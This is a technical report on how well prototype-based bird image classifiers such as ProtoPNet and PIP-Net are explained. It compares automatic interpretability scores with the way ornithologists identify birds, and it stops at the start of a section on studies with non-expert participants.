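# Judging prototype explanations with expert users: ornithologists, birders and bird classifiers

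## How prototype explanations work and how ornithologists identify birds

A part-prototype model classifies an input by comparing parts of it with example parts learned in training, called prototypes, and adding up the similarities. The model stores each prototype as a vector, a list of numbers, but the user sees it as a patch of a training image. The explanation takes the form "this part of the bird resembles that part of a known species". Ordinary image classifiers give only a label, so researchers usually explain their output afterwards with a separate tool, often an attribution map, which is an image overlay that marks the regions that influenced the output.

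In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), the model that started this line of work, with bird identification as their first case. They presented it as reasoning much as ornithologists do when they explain an identification, by pointing to features such as a head or a wing bar and combining the evidence. Whether such explanations help people who know birds is a separate question, and answering it requires some knowledge of both the model's arithmetic and birds.

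Many models build on this design. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, collected 53 papers on part-prototype models from leading venues, 42 of them on images and one on sound. Some later models share prototypes between classes, arrange them in a decision tree, or abstain when no prototype matches well. AudioProtoPNet applies the design to bird sound, where a prototype is a patch of a spectrogram, a picture of a sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other.

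Most of the bird models are trained on the same photographs, from the dataset CUB-200-2011 (Caltech-UCSD Birds). It covers 200 species and includes a bounding box around each bird and points marking its body parts. ProtoPNet needs only species labels to learn its prototypes, though Chen and colleagues cropped the pictures to the bounding boxes in most of their experiments.

### From photograph to class score

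ProtoPNet takes a photograph resized to 224 by 224 pixels. A convolutional neural network, the standard kind of image-processing network, turns it into a 7 by 7 grid. Each of the 49 locations in the grid has a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers (the designers tried all three lengths) that encodes what the network extracted from that region of the photograph.

A prototype is a vector of the same length, so the model can measure how far it lies from each location. It subtracts one vector from the other entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up. Call the result d². The model then converts distance into similarity:

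similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

Here ε is a small positive constant that keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. Chen and colleagues do not specify its value when they describe the formula. With ε at 0.0001 and natural logarithms, a perfect match scores 9.21 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69. The similarity falls towards zero as the distance grows, but never becomes negative.

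Each prototype thus gives 49 similarity scores, one per location. These scores can be enlarged to the size of the photograph to form a heat map that shows where the match is strong. To classify the bird, the model uses only the highest of each prototype's 49 scores. In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the highest score was 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of the head of a Brewer's sparrow, which looks very similar.

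The last step is a weighted sum. Chen and colleagues gave each of the 200 species ten prototypes, or 2,000 in total. To get a species' class score, the model multiplies the 2,000 similarities by that species' weights and adds the products. The softmax function then turns the 200 class scores into probabilities. Elhadri and colleagues compare the arrangement to a scoring sheet, and a user can read it that way. In a published example, a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 for its head and 4.392 for its wing.

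Training has three stages. In the first, the network and the prototypes are trained together, while the weights linking prototypes to species stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for every other species. The training objective penalises wrong answers, pulls at least one region of every training image close to some prototype of the correct species, and pushes all regions away from the prototypes of other species. Each prototype should therefore come to represent a feature that its own species has and the others lack.

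The second stage, projection, makes the prototypes visible. Before it, a prototype is a vector with no picture attached. Projection replaces that vector with the nearest one from the training images of its species, so the prototype now matches the features of an actual patch in a single photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, confident correct predictions stay the same if projection moves the prototypes only a small enough distance. To draw the patch, they enlarge the prototype's heat map on that training photograph and cut out the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5 per cent of values.

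The third stage adjusts only the weights, and pushes those between a prototype and species other than its own towards zero, because the designers wanted few explanations of the form "this is species A because it does not look like species B".

### One invented bird

Suppose a model has three prototypes for each of two species, the marsh warbler and the reed warbler, and receives a photograph of a plain brown warbler. The figures below are made up, with ε set to 0.0001 and the weights between species set to zero. The second column gives the smallest squared distance between each prototype and any of the 49 locations.

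| Prototype | d² | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh: pale leg | 0.02 | 3.93 | 1.2 | 4.72 |
| Marsh: pale-edged wing feathers | 0.05 | 3.04 | 1.0 | 3.04 |
| Marsh: short bill | 0.20 | 1.79 | 0.9 | 1.61 |
| **Marsh warbler score** | | | | **9.37** |
| Reed: long bill | 0.10 | 2.40 | 1.1 | 2.64 |
| Reed: rufous rump | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Reed: dark leg | 0.30 | 1.47 | 0.9 | 1.32 |
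| **Reed warbler score** | | | | **5.21** |

Softmax over these two scores gives the marsh warbler a probability of about 98 per cent. The bill alone favours the reed warbler, but the legs and wing outweigh it. With the starting weights of 1 and −0.5, the scores would be 6.20 and 0.74, because each species' score would also drop by half the sum of its rival's similarities.

If grass hides the legs, the two leg prototypes still count towards the sum, because there is always a maximum similarity over the 49 locations, perhaps at a straw-coloured stem. If both similarities fall to 1.10, the scores become 5.97 and 4.88 and the probability drops to about 75 per cent. A reader of the scoring sheet would have to look at the matched region to see that it contains no leg.

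ProtoPNet does not supply the names in the left-hand column. It gives the user only two image patches and a similarity score. As Elhadri and colleagues point out, the match does not show whether colour, shape or texture produced it, and the closeness of the vectors may not match how similar the patches look to a person.

### What ornithologists look at

All About Birds' *Building Skills*, a guide from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, tells learners to start with size and shape, overall colour pattern, behaviour and habitat, and to keep a running tally of which species are likely at that place and time of year. These cues narrow the possibilities to a few similar species. The observer then looks for what birders call field marks, such as a wing bar or a ring around the eye. In this report, an identification mark is any visible or audible feature that experts use to tell one species from another.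 It is diagnostic when it separates a species from those it is confused with.

Shape is often more useful than colour for identifying birds. In *Field craft the importance of structure in bird identification*, written for the British Trust for Ornithology, Harris (2021) explains that tones of olive or grey are open to interpretation and change with light, viewing angle and season, whereas an observer can compare the length of one part of a bird with another by eye. Her main example is primary projection, which is how far the long outer flight feathers (the primaries) extend beyond the shorter inner ones (the tertials) on a folded wing. The projection is about as long as the visible tertials on a willow warbler and about half their length on a chiffchaff, which migrates less far.

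Voice and season matter most when birds look alike. *Marsh Warbler* (Chapman, 2015) sets out the criteria the Scottish Birds Records Committee uses to assess autumn reports of that species, which include both cues. The table combines Chapman's examples with those from Harris and from All About Birds' *Four Keys to Bird Identification* (2009), and adds how much of each cue a single photograph can capture.

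| Cue | A pair it helps to separate | In one photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Plumage marks | Chipping sparrow: black eye stripe, white above. American tree sparrow: brown eye stripe, grey above and below | Yes, on the side facing the camera; light alters the colours |
| Bill shape | Redshank: bill slightly longer than the head is deep. Spotted redshank: twice as long | Yes, in profile |
| Proportions | Willow warbler and chiffchaff, by primary projection | Yes, if the bird is truly side-on |
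| Size | Evening grosbeak, far larger than the similarly coloured American goldfinch | Only beside something of known size |
| Posture | Black phoebe: upright. Dark-eyed junco: horizontal | One instant of it |
| Flight and movement | Black phoebe: flies out after insects. Junco: feeds on the ground | A frozen position, without rhythm or sequence |
| Voice | Marsh warbler: hard single clicks. Reed warbler: a soft-edged churr | None |
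| Habitat | Great crested flycatcher: woodland. Western kingbird: open country | Whatever the background shows |
| Season | Marsh warbler: in Scotland mostly mid-August to late September. Blyth's reed warbler: mostly late September to mid-October | None, unless a date comes with the file |

Cropping and resizing each picture until the bird fills a square 224 pixels wide also makes a goldfinch and a grosbeak about the same size and removes most of the surrounding woodland or open country. The scoring sheet has one row per part, so a proportion, which relates two parts, can count only if the vector at a single location happens to encode it.

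Even in the original photograph, proportions are harder to recover than the table suggests. *WILDPROP* (Chasmai, Sun and Maji, 2026) lists viewpoint, hidden parts, unknown scale and perspective among the reasons why measurement from an arbitrary picture has no unique answer. Its system addresses this by searching large collections for photographs of a species in nearly the same pose, keeping up to 100 of them and pooling the ratios. The median error against physical measurements was still 10 to 20 per cent. An error of that size would hide many smaller differences between species, though not the twofold difference between willow warbler and chiffchaff.

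### Reed and marsh warblers

Expertise shows in the finer differences between species. Reed, marsh, Blyth's reed and paddyfield warblers are small brown birds of one genus, *Acrocephalus*. *Identification of taxon through fuzzy classification* (Karlsson and Hössjer, 2020) describes them as a typical case in which people with long experience can name the bird by looking at it, while others usually need to catch it and measure the length of the wing, the length of a notch in the wing's second outermost primary, and the position of that notch relative to the other wing feathers.

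Karlsson and Hössjer fitted a statistical model to 54,155 birds identified by experts, most of them caught for ringing at Falsterbo in Sweden and the rest museum specimens. Wing length averaged 66.7 mm in young reed warblers and 70.1 mm in young marsh warblers, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 mm in each species, so the two overlap. The notch averaged 11.1 mm in reed warblers and 9.5 mm in marsh warblers. Using all three measurements, the model would misidentify an estimated 2.5 per cent of young birds if the four species were equally common. Allowing more than one species as the answer in close cases cut the error to 0.6 per cent but left about 8 per cent of birds without a single name. These estimates come from simulated birds, and the model was fitted to experts' identifications, so they don't measure how often the experts were wrong.

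Chapman relies on a set of tendencies to separate the two species by eye. A marsh warbler in its first autumn is usually paler and less warm in tone than a reed warbler, with yellowish-buff underparts, paler and stouter legs, and a slightly shorter, thicker bill. Its primary projection approaches 100 per cent of the exposed tertials, compared with 70 to 85 per cent in the reed warbler. Song also helps in the breeding season. Naturalis, the Dutch natural history museum, reports that the marsh warbler often sings from the centre of a bush (*Acrocephalus palustris (Marsh Warbler)*), while the reed warbler often climbs a reed stem as it sings (*Acrocephalus scirpaceus (Reed Warbler)*).

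Almost none of these marks is reliable on its own. Up to a fifth of first-autumn marsh warblers may be warm enough in colour to pass for a dull reed warbler, and up to half of those trapped in Kenya had darker or intermediate legs. A bird can also seem to change colour when it drops from the treetops into weeds. Sharp, side-on photographs help with claws and feather spacing, but the notch, which many ringers consider the most reliable feature, cannot be seen in the field.

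Experts cannot always identify a bird with confidence. One on Fair Isle in September 2012 was silent and elusive, and brief views suggested either a marsh warbler or a Sykes's warbler, a species of another genus. The observers netted it that afternoon. All but one of the measurements they could compare fitted at least two species; the exception was the length of the notch divided by the length of the wing. In the hand, its plumage, bill and legs were typical of a marsh warbler, and the observers settled on that identification nearly nine hours after the first sighting. DNA from shed feathers showed that its mother was a marsh warbler but did not rule out a hybrid. In Cornwall in 2003, opinion on another bird was divided between the same two species until DNA showed that it was a reed warbler.

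Laboratory work supports the idea that bird experts have a perceptual advantage. By the time Shen, Mack and Palmeri published *Studying real-world perceptual expertise* in 2014, psychologists had used birding to study trained perception for over two decades. In the eye-tracking experiment *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking*, bird experts and novices of the same age saw two bird pictures in succession and judged whether they showed the same species. The experts were faster and more accurate. This makes experts the natural judges of a prototype, though the warbler example is a reason not to treat any one expert's verdict as the truth.

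### Four uses for an explanation

"Helpful" can mean several things to someone who knows birds. Four uses recur, and each has its own test of success.

- Identifying: the user wants the right name for a bird and treats the explanation as evidence. The test is whether people name more birds correctly with it than with the model's answer alone.
- Checking the model: the user has one answer in hand and must accept or reject it. An explanation succeeds if people keep the right answers and throw out the wrong ones.
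- Finding faults: someone responsible for the model looks across many answers for a systematic error, such as a habit of matching the water behind a seabird. What counts is whether the faults they report are real.
- Learning: the user hopes to remember a mark and apply it later. Only a test on new birds, without the model, can show that.

A single prototype can serve one of these uses and fail another. Chen and colleagues found that some of ProtoPNet's prototypes correspond to patches of background, and they could prune these automatically. A patch of empty sea does not help anyone learn the marks of an albatross, but it may be the most valuable patch in the set for a person looking for faults, provided that it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model computed. The patch has little plausibility, which is how convincing or sensible an explanation seems to a person. Usefulness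 is whether the explanation improves something the user does, and it depends on which of the four uses the user has in mind.

### Three levels of evidence

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) classifies methods for evaluating explanations by whether people take part and how realistic the task is.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's "functionally-grounded" level of evaluation involves no people. A researcher defines a formal proxy for explanation quality and computes it. For prototypes, this could be how often a prototype's patches fall on the same part of the bird. Such scores are easy to compute and repeat. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or the property being scored, but also allow them for immature methods or where human experiments would be unethical.

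"Human-grounded" evaluation tests explanations with people, but on simplified tasks. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say what would have to change in the picture for the model to give a different answer. Lay participants can do these tasks without knowing a reed warbler from a marsh warbler, which makes large samples affordable.

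In "application-grounded" evaluation, domain experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. For bird classifiers, ornithologists or birders with tested or documented skill could name difficult birds or vet a model's records. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for a demanding comparison with how well explanations written by people help others do the same task. For a prototype, the obvious comparison is a good field-guide note.

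They also give a reason why results from one level may not carry over to another. Experience changes the units in which people take in information, so a birder may see a short primary projection where a newcomer sees a wing. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, and also ask whether people can handle as many prototypes as simple features, given how much more a prototype can contain. They say the evaluation should match the claim, so a paper claiming that prototypes help ornithologists check identifications has to test this with ornithologists checking identifications.

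Asking an expert to rate whether a patch shows a diagnostic mark does not fit neatly into any of the levels. The expert is the right kind of person to ask, but birders do not identify birds by rating patches, and a high rating is evidence of usefulness only to the extent that it predicts how well people perform when given the explanation.

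## Automatic scores of prototype quality

Most published evidence about prototypes consists of scores computed without people. Several are in common use, and they measure different things, so a model can rank high on one and low on another.

Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, sorted the existing tests of these models under twelve properties of a good explanation. The set has the name Co-12 because every property begins with those two letters. Six properties concern content:

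- correctness, which is another name for faithfulness
- completeness, or how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers
- consistency, meaning that the same input gives the same explanation, even after retraining
- continuity, meaning that similar inputs give similar explanations
- contrastivity, meaning that different outcomes have different explanations
- covariate complexity, or how hard the features in the explanation are to understand

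Three properties concern presentation. Compactness is the explanation's size, composition is its format, and confidence is whether it comes with a reliable probability. The remaining three concern the user. Context is how well the explanation fits the user's needs, coherence (or plausibility) is how well it agrees with what the user already believes, and controllability is whether the user can change it.

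Nauta and Seifert argue that part-prototype models have some of these properties by design. The explanation lists the same similarities that the model adds up, so the sum it shows is correct. The weak point is the step that turns a vector into a picture, because the design does not guarantee that the patch shown is what produced the similarity.

The main scores cover about half of the twelve properties. None of them covers context, the property closest to usefulness.

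| Score | Takes in | Computes | Co-12 property | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | Each prototype's ten best-matching patches, and points marking body parts | How often the patches contain the same part | Covariate complexity | Whether that part separates species |
| Consistency score | Matches across many images, and marked parts | How regularly a prototype lands on one part | Covariate complexity | Whether that part separates species |
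| Stability score | The same images with and without faint noise | How often a prototype stays on the same part | Continuity | Whether it was on a useful part to begin with |
| Global and local size | The model's weights and similarities | How many prototypes the model, or one explanation, contains | Compactness | What the prototypes show |
| Single deletion | Synthetic birds with and without each part | Agreement between a part's stated importance and the effect of removing it | Correctness | Whether a person can make use of the explanation |

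### Purity

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues introduced purity together with a new part-prototype model. They began with a toy problem in which a classifier must detect pictures that contain a sun or a dog. A model could solve it with perfect accuracy using one prototype that matches both. The explanation would be very short, but nobody could say what the prototype stood for.

Purity tests for this fault using the body-part points in CUB-200-2011. For each prototype, the program finds the ten images with the highest similarity, takes a patch of 32 by 32 pixels at the matching place in each, and checks which body-part points fall inside. Nauta and colleagues define the score in words. One way to write it is:

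purity(p) = max over parts k of (number of the 10 patches that contain the centre of part k) / 10

A model's purity is the average purity of all the prototypes it uses. On test images, PIP-Net scored 0.93, ProtoPNet 0.46, ProtoPool (which shares prototypes between species) 0.36, and ProtoTree (which arranges prototypes in a decision tree) 0.14.

Some of that gap comes from the underlying network. PIP-Net scored 0.93 with ConvNeXt, a newer image network than the ResNet used in the other models, but 0.65 with a ResNet. Nauta and colleagues also enlarged PIP-Net's grid from 7 by 7 locations to 26 by 26 or 28 by 28. ProtoPNet's locations lie 32 pixels apart, so it cannot place a patch as precisely, which probably also lowers its purity somewhat.

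A good prototype can get a low score, even one that a birder would understand at once. Nauta and colleagues give the example of a prototype for anything bright blue, which might match the back of one bird and the tail of another.

A high purity score can be just as misleading. Suppose two invented species, A and B, have identical eyes but different wings. One prototype of species A matches the eye in all ten of its best-matching images, so its purity is 10/10 = 1. Because the eyes are identical, its similarity is 3.0 on a photograph of either species. With a weight of 1, it adds 3.0 to A's score in both cases, so it doesn't help the model or a birder tell the two species apart.

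A second prototype responds to A's white wing bar. Its patches contain the centre of the wing in six images and only the centre of the back in the other four, so its purity is 0.6. Its similarity is 3.0 on A and 0.7 on B, and this difference of 2.3 is evidence for A. Purity therefore ranks the two prototypes in the wrong order for telling A from B.

Nauta and Seifert suggest a separate test, which checks whether a second, simple classifier can predict the species from the similarities. This test would catch the eye prototype, because a classifier given only that prototype's similarities could do no better than guess between A and B.

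Another attempt appears in a comparison of several models by Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*. They sort a prototype's similarities over all test images into ten bins and compute the entropy, a measure of spread:

entropy = −Σ h(u) log h(u), where h(u) is the share of images in bin u

They treat low entropy as a sign that the prototype discriminates between classes. But a prototype that matched the eye of every bird equally well would put all the images into one bin, giving an entropy of zero, the best possible value.

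### Consistency and stability

Huang and colleagues proposed two related scores in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2023). Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, describe the first as a check on whether a prototype keeps landing on the same body part. The second checks whether it stays there when the researcher adds noise too faint for a person to see. In outline:

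consistency(p) = max over parts k of the share of images in which p lands on part k

stability(p) = the share of images in which p lands on the same part before and after the noise

Suppose a prototype lands on the wing in 160 of 200 photographs, and noise moves it to a different part in 30 of the 200. In this simplified form, its consistency is 160/200, or 0.80, and its stability is 170/200, or 0.85. The eye prototype from the example above could score 1 on both.

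The name "consistency" can be confusing. In Nauta and Seifert's list, it means that a retrained model gives the same explanation, but the score called consistency is closer to purity, and Schlinge and colleagues classify it under covariate complexity.

Implementations also differ. Schlinge and colleagues draw a box around a prototype's match in each test image, record the percentage for each body part that falls inside, and average the percentages over the parts. If each percentage is the share of images in which the box contains that part, a box around the whole bird would always score close to the maximum, even though a score for part-like prototypes should reward boxes around individual parts.

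Turbé and colleagues point out a limitation of all versions that use CUB-200-2011. The dataset marks each part with a single point and no outline, so researchers have to draw a box of fixed size and treat it as the part, which gives an eye and a wing the same area.

A counterpart to stability, which needs no part labels, is whether the similarity score itself changes when an image is altered. Nauta and Seifert report experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues in which image compression and added noise drastically reduced ProtoPNet's similarity scores, although the pictures looked the same to people. Training on such altered images helped but lowered accuracy somewhat.

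### Compactness

Nauta and colleagues count prototypes in two ways. Global size is the number of prototypes with at least one non-zero weight, and local size is the number that play a part in explaining one photograph, with a similarity above 0.1. A related figure is sparsity:

sparsity = number of zero weights / number of all weights

In one comparison on CUB-200-2011, ProtoPNet had 2,000 prototypes and used all of them in each explanation. PIP-Net with ConvNeXt had 495 and used about 10 per photograph, of which 4 concerned the predicted species. A birder in the field would have time to look at four patches, but not 2,000. However, explanation size does not measure prototype quality. A single prototype that represented both sun and dog would give the smallest possible explanation, but it would be a poor one because it mixes two unrelated concepts.

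Sizes from different papers can't be compared without checking how each paper defines size. PIP-Net with a ResNet had a local size of 12 when its designers measured it and 68 when Schlinge and colleagues did. Schlinge and colleagues divided each similarity by the highest one in the image before applying the 0.1 threshold, and their formula can include prototypes with zero weight. The two groups also trained the model differently.

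### Deleting parts of synthetic birds

None of the scores so far measures whether the part shown affected the decision. Removing the part and checking whether the model's output changes tests this directly.

It is difficult to test a prototype by masking parts of real photographs. A bird with a grey rectangle over its head is unlike anything in the training set, so the output may change because the picture is strange. The outline of the masked area can also reveal what was there. Many parts come in pairs or larger sets, which creates another problem. Nauta and Seifert note that a prototype of a car tyre will still match if the researcher masks only one of the four tyres.

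Hesse and colleagues avoided these problems with FunnyBirds (2023), a dataset of computer-drawn birds. *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) describes how it was built. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, chosen from 26 designs, and each of the 50 species is a unique combination. The 50,000 training images include birds with parts missing, so the model has already seen birds without beaks during training. Another 5,000 images are used for testing.

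The program first converts an explanation into an importance for each part, by adding up the values of the heat map or box that fall on it. It then removes the parts one at a time and records how far the score for the bird's species drops. The single-deletion score compares the two rankings:

SD = 1/2 + (1 / 2N) × Σ ρ(importance of each part, drop in class score when that part is missing)

The sum runs over N test images, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree and −1 when one reverses the other. An SD of 1 is therefore a perfect score, and 0.5 means no correlation. The figures below are an invented example for one image.

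| Part | Importance in the explanation | Drop in score when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 50 | 4.0 |
| Wings | 30 | 1.0 |
| Tail | 20 | 3.0 |
| Feet | 10 | 0.5 |
| Eyes | 5 | 0.2 |

The rankings differ only in the order of wings and tail, which gives ρ = 0.9 and an SD of 0.95 for the image. SD depends only on the order, so the score drops only slightly when the explanation ranks the wings above the tail, even though the tail had three times the effect.

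FunnyBirds also includes a target sensitivity test, which measures contrastivity by checking whether an explanation picks out the parts that distinguish a class, and four tests that make up a completeness score. The preservation check keeps only the parts that the explanation marks as important and tests whether the model's answer stays the same. The deletion check removes those parts and tests whether the answer changes. The controlled synthetic data check compares them with sets of parts known to be sufficient. Distractibility concerns the parts that do not matter.

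An explanation based on the useless eye prototype would get full credit under single deletion. If the model relies on the eye, removing it lowers the model's score, so an explanation that ranks the eye first is faithful even though it does not help a birder name the bird.

The cartoon species in FunnyBirds differ by whole parts. Real warbler species are harder to tell apart because their proportions and shades overlap. A model that gives faithful explanations on FunnyBirds therefore might not do so after training on photographs.

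### Replacing boxes with similarity maps

For most methods, the FunnyBirds tests use a heat map as the explanation. For ProtoPNet, Hesse and colleagues instead used rectangles, each filled with the prototype's highest similarity value. Opłatek and colleagues replaced the rectangles with the underlying similarity maps, summed with the same weights. The model and its 94 per cent accuracy stayed the same, but all six scores changed.

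| FunnyBirds test | Boxes | Similarity maps |
|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Target sensitivity | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Distractibility | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Controlled synthetic data check | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Preservation check | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Deletion check | 0.93 | 0.89 |

A rectangle has to enclose everything between the strong points of a map, including parts where the map is blank. In one example, the rectangle covered almost the whole bird and gave the eyes an importance of 333, while the map gave them zero. These extra parts lower the single deletion score because they make the ranking wrong. They raise three of the completeness scores because an explanation that marks nearly everything as important rarely misses an important part.

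These are corrected figures. Opłatek and colleagues found an error in the FunnyBirds team's released code after a conference had accepted their own paper. With the error, ProtoPNet's single-deletion score was 0.24, which wrongly suggested that its explanations tended to rank the parts backwards. Fixing the code raised the score by 0.51, while switching from boxes to maps raised it by 0.08. The 0.24 figure is unreliable wherever it appears in the literature.

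Real photographs show a similar effect. Nauta and Seifert cite work by Xu-Darme and colleagues that measured how many of ProtoTree's prototype patches missed the bird completely. With the usual method, which enlarges the similarity map to the size of the photograph, 35 per cent did. With prototypical relevance propagation, which traces a similarity back through the network to the pixels, 0.5 per cent did. A person judging the patches from the usual method would conclude that about a third of the model's prototypes were background.

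### Prototypes that depend on the rest of the image

Enlarging the map assumes that the vector at the top left of the grid describes the top left of the photograph. But each layer of a deep network combines neighbouring regions, so by the last layer a single vector can contain information from a large part of the image. When a prototype's patch shows a leg, the reeds behind the leg may also contribute to the similarity.

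Sacha and colleagues (2024) called this problem spatial misalignment. Their finding, as Turbé and colleagues summarise it, is that part-prototype models tend to put the regions that matter for the classification in the wrong place. The test leaves the displayed patch alone and alters the rest of the picture. If the patch really contains what the prototype matched, its similarity should hardly change. Schlinge and colleagues use two of the resulting measures:

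similarity change = |s(original) − s(altered)| / s(original)

location change = 1 − IoU(box in the original, box in the altered image)

Here s is the prototype's similarity score, and IoU (intersection over union) is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a pale-leg prototype has a similarity of 3.93, and noise everywhere except on the leg cuts this to 2.00, the similarity change is 1.93 / 3.93, or 49 per cent, even though the leg itself is unchanged.

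This undermines purity and consistency, which both rely on the patch's position being correct. It also affects any study that asks experts about prototypes, because an ornithologist who calls the leg patch diagnostic is right about the leg, but the model may have used something else.

### Birds classified from car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested how much a bird classifier's accuracy depends on the content of its prototypes. They gave ProtoViT, a part-prototype model built on a vision transformer, prototypes taken from photographs of cars. Its best version identified 85.7 per cent of the birds in CUB-200-2011 correctly, compared with 87.2 per cent using bird prototypes. Two other versions reached 83.6 and 77.8 per cent with car prototypes, down from 86.1 and 84.5 per cent.

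The resulting explanations are absurd. They match blue birds to blue cars, and one identifies a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly by the similarity between its eye and a car headlight, which scores 3.23 out of 4.

The experiment shows that high accuracy does not guarantee meaningful prototypes. It is not evidence that published bird models have hidden faults of this kind, because no ordinary training run would produce such a model. The other scores might not expose the problem either. Compactness does not change, because the number of prototypes stays the same. Purity is calculated only from the bird patches that a prototype matches, so a headlight that reliably matched birds' eyes would get a high score. Anyone who looked at the prototypes would notice the cars, though Baniecki and Biecek warn that small patches could make even this substitution hard to spot. They also show how easily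 a viewer can find a reason for a match afterwards, such as that the wing and the car door are both black.

### Why computed scores are still needed

Nauta and Seifert acknowledge that scores based on agreement with labelled regions have correlated poorly with what people do in experiments. For example, they cite HIVE, a study with lay participants that found almost no correlation between how well heat maps located the object and how confident people were when predicting the model's output.

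One argument for computing scores anyway is that they cost less than user studies. Schlinge and colleagues could apply their metrics to three models and a pruned variant, with four training runs of each, without recruiting participants. Other researchers can also repeat the calculation exactly. The FunnyBirds error would have been much harder to find if the evidence had been people's opinions.

The stronger reason is that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. In one study that Nauta and Seifert review, Rymarczyk and colleagues asked participants how certain they were that a patch was distinctive for its class. Nauta and Seifert point out that the answers measure agreement with the participants' expectations, not whether the model reasons that way. Even an expert ornithologist could not tell from a picture of a leg that half the similarity came from the reeds,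 but removing the reeds and running the model again would show it.

Ratings may not predict usefulness either. In a study of text and tabular data that Nauta and Seifert also cite, Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how well they could use it to anticipate the model's output.

This defence applies to single deletion and the misalignment measures, which change the image and record how the model responds. It does not apply to purity or the consistency score, which compare patches with human-supplied part labels. Nauta and Seifert place such measures close to coherence, on the plausibility side. They are a quick but limited substitute for human opinion, since the label is "wing" where an expert might say "short primary projection". Comparing patches with regions that experts have marked is a separate method. Compactness tests neither faithfulness nor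 plausibility.

Faithfulness tests should come before expert evaluation, because there is little point in asking an expert about a patch that the model did not rely on.

### Results from 2025

Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet (with and without pruning of background prototypes), ProtoPool and PIP-Net on 22 metrics, 13 of them new to these models. To make the comparison even, they gave every model the same ResNet-50 network and 7 by 7 grid. They expected lower accuracy than in the original papers because their training setup was not optimal. Some of their results on CUB-200-2011, averaged over four runs, are below.

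| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes active per photograph | Negative weights for each positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 | 0.25 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1% | 1,892 | 1,262 | 0.19 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 | 0.54 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 | 0.00 |

Negative weights produce the "not like species B" reasoning that ProtoPNet's designers wanted to avoid. ProtoPool has one negative weight for every two positive ones, and PIP-Net has none by design.

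PIP-Net also kept its prototypes furthest apart within the image and changed least when the researchers altered brightness, contrast and sharpness. Schlinge and colleagues find the second result unsurprising, since PIP-Net's training rewards it for giving the same answer to two altered versions of a picture. A high score therefore confirms that the training worked, but it is still unknown whether the prototypes mean more to a person.

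ProtoPNet did better on background overlap. Its patches overlapped the background less than PIP-Net's, while ProtoPool's overlapped it most. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that prototypes shared between species tend to capture background because many species appear against the same backgrounds. Background overlap could matter more than the number of prototypes to someone learning field marks.

They also conclude that background prototypes still contribute to ProtoPNet's decisions, because pruning lowered its accuracy. The evidence for this is thin, since accuracy on CUB-200-2011 fell by only 1.1 percentage points, while the standard deviation between runs was 1.3 points before pruning and 1.8 after. On a set of animal photographs, accuracy rose slightly.

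ProtoFM, a newer model from Turbé and colleagues, adds about a million trainable parameters to a large pretrained image network without changing the network itself. They evaluated it on FunnyBirds, where exact part outlines replace the fixed-size boxes, and report that it outperforms earlier part-prototype models across a range of interpretability metrics. As with purity and PIP-Net, the model's designers chose the tests. One of those tests measures how consistently patches are assigned to prototypes, which several of ProtoFM's training objectives reward.

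### How often researchers test explanations with people

Computed scores also dominate outside bird classification. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for English-language papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Excluding reviews and workshop papers, they found 18,254, of which 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract.

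Three people scored each of the 253 papers. A paper passed if it reported any experiment in which people tested the proposed method. It failed if it only claimed to be explainable by design or only compared the method's output with human labels, so a prototype paper that reported only purity would fail. After 16 off-topic papers were removed, 128 of the remaining 237 passed, which is 54 per cent of the papers that mentioned human testing and 0.7 per cent of all 18,254 papers.

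The second percentage is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers, so their search of titles and abstracts would have missed any experiment mentioned only in the body of a paper. The search terms they list do not include "user study", one of the most common names for such an experiment. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which evaluated explanations with users. They say that even a tenfold error would leave the rate at 7 per cent.

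A paper could pass without good evidence. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not give the number of participants, and many did not describe the participants' expertise. Many relied on students, and a number of those that recruited domain experts had only two or three.

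## Experiments with participants who are not bird experts

Researchers who test prototypes with people usually recruit members of the public, many through crowdsourcing websites, which pay people to do short tasks online. These participants can show whether a patch makes sense to an ordinary viewer, which a computed score can only estimate.

The experiments ask four different questions:

- Does the prototype show one recognisable thing?
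- Does it look like the part of the new photograph that the model matched to it?
- Can a person work out the model's answer from the explanation?
- Can a person tell when that answer is wrong?

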